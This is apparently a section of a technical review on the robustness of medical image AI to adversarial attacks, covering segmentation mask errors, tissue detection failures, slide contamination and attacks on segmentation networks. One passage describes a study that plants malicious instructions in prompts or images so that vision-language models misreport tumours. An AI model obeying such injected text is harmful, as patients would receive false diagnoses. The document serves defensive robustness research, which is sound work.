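Computing time is one obstacle to adversarial training. Each training step needs an attack first, so PGD with ten steps multiplies the number of passes through the network by about eleven. At an assumed 100 tiles per second, one round of ordinary training on 50 million tiles would take about six days on one graphics card, and the adversarial version about 64 days. Training on ready-made universal patterns would be much faster, because the software would only have to add one to each tile. The model might then learn to ignore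 those patterns but remain vulnerable to new ones, so the test would have to include patterns computed on the trained model itself.

A developer could also leave the encoder unchanged and train only the aggregator, using features from altered tiles. This would suit attacks on a few tiles, since the aggregator could learn to give less weight to a tile whose features lie far from all the others. However, the features of a tile containing a small metastasis can be just as isolated, so the developer would need to count missed small tumours separately, as well as measure accuracy under attack.

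## Segmentation errors in practice and their effect on attacks

An attacker's lesion mask determines which pixels change, and a hospital's tissue mask determines which parts of a slide reach the model. Either mask can include areas it should exclude or miss areas it should include.

| Mask | Error | Effect on an attack | Effect on the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's lesion mask | Marks lesion as background | More room, often where the model is sensitive | Alters pixels that a doctor needs |
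| Attacker's lesion mask | Marks background as lesion | Less room | None; the lesion stays intact |
| Hospital's tissue mask | Marks glass, ink or debris as tissue | A perturbation there reaches the model | Irrelevant content can influence the result |
| Hospital's tissue mask | Marks tissue as glass | A perturbation there never reaches the model | The model may miss disease without any attack |

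The usual measure of segmentation quality doesn't distinguish between the two directions. The Dice score compares a mask A with an expert's outline B:

Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|),

where the bars stand for area and a score of 1 means perfect agreement. A mask that misses 10% of a lesion and adds nothing scores 0.947. A mask that covers the whole lesion and adds an area of background one-tenth its size scores 0.952. The scores are nearly equal, but only the mask that misses part of the lesion lets the attacker alter diagnostic pixels.

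### A 10% error in each direction

Suppose an image has 1,000 by 1,000 pixels and the model is five times as sensitive to a lesion pixel as to a background pixel. If each background pixel counts as 1 and each lesion pixel as 5, the largest increase in loss that the masked-gradient formula predicts is proportional to the total inside the attacker's mask.

| Image | Accurate mask | Mask misses 10% of the lesion | Mask gives up 10% of the background |
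|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion fills 20% | 800,000 | 900,000 | 720,000 |
| Lesion fills 90% | 100,000 | 550,000 | 90,000 |

When the lesion is small, either error changes the attack's strength by little more than a tenth. When the lesion nearly fills the image, as tumour can fill a pathology tile, missing 10% of it makes the attack 5.5 times as strong. Poor segmentation can therefore make an attack work better, especially when there is little background. The drawback for the attacker is that the attack then changes diagnostic tissue, although a simple variance test may miss noise there that it would detect in an empty area.

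A slide with 10,000 tiles of tissue and 45,000 of glass has about the same proportion of bare glass as the breast cancer collection described earlier (82%). If the hospital's mask keeps 10% of the glass, the model receives 4,500 extra tiles, and glass makes up 31% of its input. Under mean pooling, an attacker who alters only glass would control 31% of the slide's result. Under attention pooling, the share depends on the weights those tiles receive.

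If tissue detection drops 10% of the tissue, the danger depends on which tiles it drops. A metastasis of three neighbouring tiles would disappear completely in one slide in a thousand if the losses were scattered at random, but in close to one in ten if the detector missed a single connected piece of tissue. Real errors are more likely to be connected, because the detector tends to miss the whole of a pale or faded area.

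### How well MedSAM outlines a lesion

Ghosh and colleagues rely on MedSAM to keep their perturbation off the diagnostic region. Ma, He and colleagues (2024), in *Segment anything in medical images*, built MedSAM by training SAM, a general segmentation model, on about 1.57 million medical images with outlines. They tested it on 86 tasks with data from the same sources as the training images and on 60 with new datasets or unfamiliar targets. On one of those 60, cancer of the nasopharynx (the upper throat), the median Dice score was 87.8%. At that score, a mask the same size as the tumour would leave about 12% of it uncovered.

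Segmentation accuracy probably varies with the type of image. CT, MRI and endoscopy dominate MedSAM's training data, and Ma and colleagues warn that the model may do worse on less common types, such as mammograms. Pathology images are also less common. *Language-Guided Segmentation of Medical Images*, a review, reports that in early tests the original SAM segmented chest radiographs and skin images better than abdominal CT and histopathology. The additional training on medical images may have changed that ranking.

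*Generalisation of automatic tumour segmentation in histopathological whole-slide images* reports how well MedSAM segmented tumours in eight slide collections. The researchers gave MedSAM either a box around the tumour, taken from a manual outline, or a box around all the tissue. They also scored the tumour box itself as if it were the mask.

| Mask | Lowest mean Dice | Average of the eight collections | Highest mean Dice |
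|---|---|---|---|
| MedSAM, box around the tumour | 66% | 79% | 89% |
| MedSAM, box around all tissue | 28% | 47% | 64% |
| Tumour box alone, without MedSAM | 60% | 72% | 82% |

When given the location, MedSAM improved on the plain box by only about seven points. The plain box may suit a cautious attacker better because it contains the whole tumour. A Dice score of 72% implies that the box is about 1.8 times as large as the tumour, so an attacker who used it as the mask would give up background equal to about 0.8 times the tumour's area, which is a minor loss on a slide with a small tumour.

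When MedSAM wasn't given the tumour's location, its Dice score fell to 47% on average. A mask covering all the tissue would get the same score if tumour made up 31% of the tissue. With such a mask, the attacker could perturb only the bare glass and not the normal tissue, where a perturbation is harder to see and more likely to reach the model. Readers can't tell from the Dice score alone whether MedSAM made this error or missed parts of the tumour.

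If segmentation is a bottleneck, as Ghosh and colleagues suggest, these results suggest that finding the lesion is the harder task, since a rough box is enough to protect it. Automatic outlining is also difficult because, as Ma and colleagues point out, one clinician may want the liver tumour outlined and another the whole liver on the same CT scan. An attacker's software would have to make that choice for every image.

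### How often tissue detection fails

The best figures for the hospital's segmentation come from prostate biopsies. *The impact of tissue detection on diagnostic artificial intelligence algorithms* (Boman, Mulliqi and colleagues, 2025) compared thresholding with UNet++, a neural network that the researchers trained on 33,823 slides. Both methods ran on slides shrunk to 8 µm per pixel. The researchers measured accuracy on about 4,300 slides with carefully checked masks and counted complete failures in a larger test collection.

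| Measure | Thresholding | UNet++ |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the tissue found | 98.0% | 98.4% |
| Share of the detected area that was tissue | 96.5% | 94.6% |
| Slides on which it found no tissue | 138 of 27,272 (0.51%) | 24 of 27,272 (0.09%) |

Only thresholding failed on 116 slides, and both methods failed on another 22. The abstract gives these two counts as the failures, but the totals are higher. The checked masks came from thresholding with settings adjusted for each slide, which Boman and colleagues note partly explains why thresholding scored better on the second measure.

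Both averages are far better than the 10% errors in the example above. With the network's figures, that example would lose about 160 tissue tiles and keep about 560 tiles' worth of glass, or 1.2% of all the glass. But results vary widely between laboratories. Thresholding found no tissue on 87 of 2,435 slides from Lodz (3.6%), compared with 7 of 14,907 from the Stockholm collection (0.05%). A hospital therefore can't assume that a published error rate applies to its own slides.

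To see whether these errors matter, Boman and colleagues ran the same cancer-grading model with each set of masks. Overall agreement with pathologists did not differ significantly, but the predicted grade changed on 163 of 11,350 slides (1.4%), including 120 of the 3,459 with cancer (3.5%). In four examples they show, the choice of mask determined whether the grade was right, and they think clinicians would probably not have noticed the errors.

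The 3.5% is the share of cancer slides on which the two masks led to different grades, not an error rate, because either grade or both could be wrong. Each grade was a majority vote over 30 predictions from altered copies of the images. If those alterations were random, a few borderline grades might have changed even with the same mask. Running the model twice with each mask would separate that effect from the effect of tissue detection. On the other hand, the comparison left out the most serious failures, the slides on which either method found no tissue.

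Complete failures should be easy to catch, because a slide without tiles can't produce a normal result. Losing one fragment out of several is more dangerous, because the model still gives a grade. A hospital could run both detectors and have a person check slides when the masks differ substantially. Dedicated tools could also help. Tommasino and Rinaldi cite HistoQC, an open-source program for checking slide quality, and AtlasPatch, which uses a foundation model to find tissue and cut tiles. Such tools also need testing on local slides, because Boman and colleagues note that the open-source pipelines they reviewed were published without figures for how accurately they detected tissue.

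### What discarding the glass protects

If the mask excludes an area and stays fixed during the attack, the model's output doesn't depend on the pixels in that area, so their gradient is exactly zero. A better optimisation method can't change that. Discarding glass is therefore a stronger protection than adding noise or filtering, because an attacker can often account for those.

The protection is incomplete at the edges of the tissue, where tiles can contain both tissue and glass. Boman and colleagues used tiles about 256 µm wide for grading and kept those with at least 10% tissue. If a biopsy core is 1 mm wide and lies parallel to the tile grid, the kept strip will be about 1.2 mm wide on average, so roughly 17% of the model's input will be glass. For a surgical specimen 20 mm wide, the same calculation gives 1%. A background attack would therefore have much more usable glass, relative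 to the tissue, on thin biopsies than on large specimens. A hospital could replace the glass in edge tiles with a uniform colour, but it would need to check that this didn't disturb the encoder.

An attacker might also try to make the detector mistake altered glass for tissue. If a scan has 0.25 µm per pixel, each pixel in a copy at 8 µm per pixel averages 32 by 32 original pixels. This reduces independent noise of 16 grey levels to 0.5, which is unlikely to affect the mask. An even darkening of the glass from 240 to 224 would survive the averaging, but a brightness threshold of 195, for example, would still classify the area as glass. Coarse, faint texture is a more plausible risk, because the thresholding method that Boman and colleagues used begins with a filter that responds to local contrast. However, the method's later steps remove thin objects and unusual colours, and the researchers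 did not test it on deliberately altered slides.

None of this removes perturbations on normal tissue. To discard those, the hospital would have to keep only the lesion, which means finding the disease before the diagnostic model has seen the slide. If that step missed a lesion, the model would never see it. A stricter mask therefore leaves an attacker less area to perturb but makes the diagnosis depend more on the mask.

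### Foreign tissue and attention

Even a perfect tissue mask includes any tissue from another patient that has contaminated the slide. Fragments can stick to a tool, travel between samples during processing or float from one slide to the next in a water bath. Pathologists learn to recognise and ignore them. *Tissue contamination challenges the credibility of machine learning models* (Irmakci, Nateghi et al., 2023) cites surveys that found such contaminants on up to 3% of slides, with an average size of 1 mm². In these surveys, 0.4% of the contaminants were judged to carry a high risk of misdiagnosis. At the 3% rate, a laboratory that produces a million slides a year would have about 30,000 contaminated slides, 120 of them high-risk.

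Irmakci and colleagues trained four attention-based slide models. Three analysed placenta slides, one to detect a disease of the blood vessels, one to estimate the length of the pregnancy, and one to classify visible lesions. The fourth detected cancer in prostate biopsies. They then took random tiles from slides of other tissue, such as bladder or bowel, and added their features to those of the patient's slide. A contamination level of 10% means ten foreign tiles for every 100 of the patient's own. They kept all the original tiles unaltered.

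| Model | Added tissue | Result without it | Result with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placental vessel disease | 1% prostate | Balanced accuracy 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Length of pregnancy | 5% bladder | Average error 1.66 weeks | 2.37 weeks |
| Placental lesions | 20% blood | 4 slides wrongly labelled as clots | 26.5 on average |
| Prostate cancer | 10% bladder | 20 false positives on 314 slides | 51 on average |

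The paper's abstract gives the error for 10% bladder as 2.37 weeks, but the results section gives 2.37 weeks for 5% and 3.36 weeks for 10%. Either way, the model's estimates became less accurate.

Attention partly explains these results. Suppose that the foreign tiles together receive a share b of the attention and have average features c, weighted by attention. If the patient's tiles alone would give z, the slide's features move by

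b × (c − z).

At 10% contamination, b would be 9% if the model gave foreign and original tiles equal attention on average. Irmakci and colleagues found that models often gave foreign tiles more. The pregnancy model, for instance, gave an average prostate tile twice as much attention as a placental one, which would raise b to 17%. High attention did not always cause errors. The same model gave umbilical cord tiles a lot of attention, but its estimates hardly changed, presumably because c − z pointed in a direction that had little effect on the final layers' output.

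The direction of the errors also depended on the type of foreign tissue. Bladder, bowel and fallopian tube produced false positives in the vessel disease model, while blood, umbilical cord and prostate produced false negatives. An attacker could therefore choose a tissue to produce a particular error without changing any original pixels.

In a further test, the researchers picked the ten bladder tiles with the highest attention and added them to every prostate case. The model then gave false positives on 306 of 316 cases without cancer (97%). The paper gives the total area of the ten tiles as 0.033 mm². That fits tiles at 40× magnification, but the prostate model used 20×, where ten tiles would cover about 0.14 mm². Either area is much smaller than an average contaminant. A single core with 15 mm² of tissue would have about 1,080 tiles at 20×, so ten more would add less than 1%.

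Irmakci and colleagues stress that their alterations require no access to the model. This is true of the random tiles, but they needed the attention weights to choose the ten most influential ones. The last test therefore resembles an attack more than an accident. It also shows how much selection matters, because the ten chosen tiles caused far more false positives than a random 10% did.

All these contaminants were added digitally, after encoding, and each kind came from only one slide. Real fragments may overlap the patient's tissue or be out of focus, and different bladder slides could give different results. Cases from ordinary slides suggest the problem also occurs in practice. Irmakci and colleagues cite a test on 80 slides in which one floating fragment caused a false diagnosis of metastasis, and a test on 34 slides in which the only false positive for pancreatic cancer came from stomach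 tissue picked up by the needle.

Screening slides for foreign tissue would need a different kind of segmentation, one that recognises organs. Irmakci and colleagues doubt that this is practical, because the screening model would have to recognise every tissue and disease, and such a model would make the specialised ones unnecessary. This may be too pessimistic, since a screener for prostate biopsies would only have to detect tiles that look unlike prostate and flag them for a person to check. It would also flag rare prostate diseases, so whether a laboratory could use it would depend on the number of false alarms.

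### Marks and written instructions

Pen marks and labels are off-target content too, and models can learn to rely on them. Irmakci and colleagues cite a study in which chest X-ray models identified COVID-19 from hospital-specific markings rather than from the lungs. Boman and colleagues say that pathologists' pen marks create similar misleading shortcuts in slides, and that one benefit of tissue detection is removing them.

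Vision-language models add a further risk because they can read text in an image, and the meaning of that text may influence them without any computed perturbation. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* examines whether malicious instructions can manipulate a model's answer about the presence of a tumour. The researchers submitted images from 18 patients with confirmed cancer, including three stained tissue images, to Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5, GPT-4o and Reka Core. They placed the instructions in the text prompt, in the image itself or in an image shown before it.

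With only three tissue images, even an attack that succeeded on all of them could have a true success rate as low as 29% on such images. The five models are also several generations old, and newer ones may respond differently to text in images.

Visible text doesn't fit the usual perturbation budgets. Black letters on white glass change some pixels by nearly 255 grey levels but may cover well under 1% of the image. Because the letters need so little background, the claim that scarce background protects an image is weakest for visible text. Segmentation can help on slides, where tissue detection may remove text on bare glass before the software cuts the tiles. It gives no protection if the vision-language model also receives a thumbnail of the whole slide or a photograph of its label.

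Contaminants, stray marks and labels show that content outside the diagnostic region can change a model's answer, but they are weaker evidence about adversarial perturbations than an experiment with an attack. A piece of bladder or a pen stroke is a large, visible change, and a model affected by it may still be unaffected by a change of 4/255. Nobody searches for the most damaging version of an accident, so error rates from accidents can understate what an attacker could achieve. Accidents are better evidence of everyday risk. Irmakci and colleagues describe deliberate attacks on pathology images as so far unobserved, but contaminants as "already inside the building".

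### Attacks on the segmentation model

An attacker can also target the segmentation itself. In an early study, *Impact of Adversarial Examples on Deep Learning Models for Biomedical Image Segmentation*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019) tried to make a network draw an outline of the attacker's choice. They attacked two U-Nets, a common type of segmentation network, one that outlined the optic disc in photographs of the retina and one that outlined skin lesions. The target for each image was the mask of another, randomly chosen image, so that the false outline would look realistic.

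The attack repeatedly changes the image to make each pixel's predicted label match the target mask. In the basic version, every pixel contributes to the gradient, including those that already have the desired label. The improved version uses only the pixels that don't yet match the target and adjusts the step size as the match improves. Ozbulak and colleagues measured the match by intersection over union, the area shared by the predicted and target masks divided by the total area they cover together. The improvements raised it from 47% to 97% for the optic disc and from 43% to 89% for skin lesions, and reduced the overall change to the image.

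They describe the changes as mostly invisible, but the largest change to a single pixel value averaged 0.17 and 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, or more than 40/255. These changes exceed the limits used in most of the attacks on classifiers. The results also don't include the overlap between the target and the network's original output. Two optic discs can have similar positions and shapes, so part of the 97% may have existed before the attack.

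*Resilience of UNet-Based Models Under Adversarial Conditions in Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) tests networks that outline cell nuclei in stained tissue. It compares a U-Net with a more complex version, Att-UNet++, on 66 test tiles. At ε = 0.03 (about 8/255), PGD lowered the U-Net's Dice score by 61% of its original value and Att-UNet++'s by 66%.

The paper reports a higher Dice score for Att-UNet++ in one comparison and for the U-Net in another, so it is unclear which network is more accurate without an attack. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 appeared to do as much damage as some attacks, but its mean squared change was at least 11 times that of any perturbation within the attack's limit. The study supports the finding that small computed changes can severely disrupt the segmentation of nuclei, but it does not support ranking the two networks or ranking noise against attacks.

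A tissue detector could be vulnerable in the same way. If an attack made it mark a tumour as glass, the diagnostic model would never receive the tumour's tiles, however robust that model was. Boman and colleagues' detector, UNet++, is related to the networks in these experiments. They trained it with random noise, blur and compression but not with adversarial examples. The attack would have to work after the image was reduced to 8 µm per pixel and make the detector label a large connected area of dark tissue as glass, which could be harder than moving the outline of a nucleus. It would also leave a visible gap in the mask, so comparing the mask with a thumbnail of the slide, or with a mask made by simple thresholding, might reveal it.

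Neither segmentation study attacked MedSAM or another model that segments from a user-drawn box, so their success rates may not apply to such models. The box limits the region the model segments, but a perturbation inside it could still move the outline. Tests should vary the box as well as the image, because an attack computed for one box might fail when a user draws a slightly larger one. This possible vulnerability matters little for an attack like MedFocusLeak, because the attacker runs MedSAM and wants an accurate mask.

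### Varying the quality of the mask

None of these studies varied mask quality while measuring both attack success and how easily people or software detected the attack. The claim that segmentation quality determines both has therefore not been tested directly.

Such a test could start from expert outlines and introduce errors of known size. Researchers would shrink the outline used for the attacker's mask until it missed 5%, 10% or 20% of the lesion, or enlarge it until it included the same area of background. The attack would otherwise stay the same. In a control series, they would add or remove equal areas of background far from the lesion, to separate the effect of altering the lesion from the effect of giving the attack more or less area to change. Readers and detection software would then examine the same images, with no indication of which were altered.

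For slides, the researchers would keep the altered image fixed and vary the tissue mask. One series of masks would include increasing amounts of altered glass, and another would remove increasing amounts of tissue, both in scattered tiles and in connected pieces. The researchers would also need to apply the same masks to unaltered slides, because losing tissue can cause a wrong diagnosis without an attack. If the calculations above are right, a mask that misses part of the lesion should strengthen the perturbation's effect, and a mask that keeps more glass should help only an attacker who has altered that glass.
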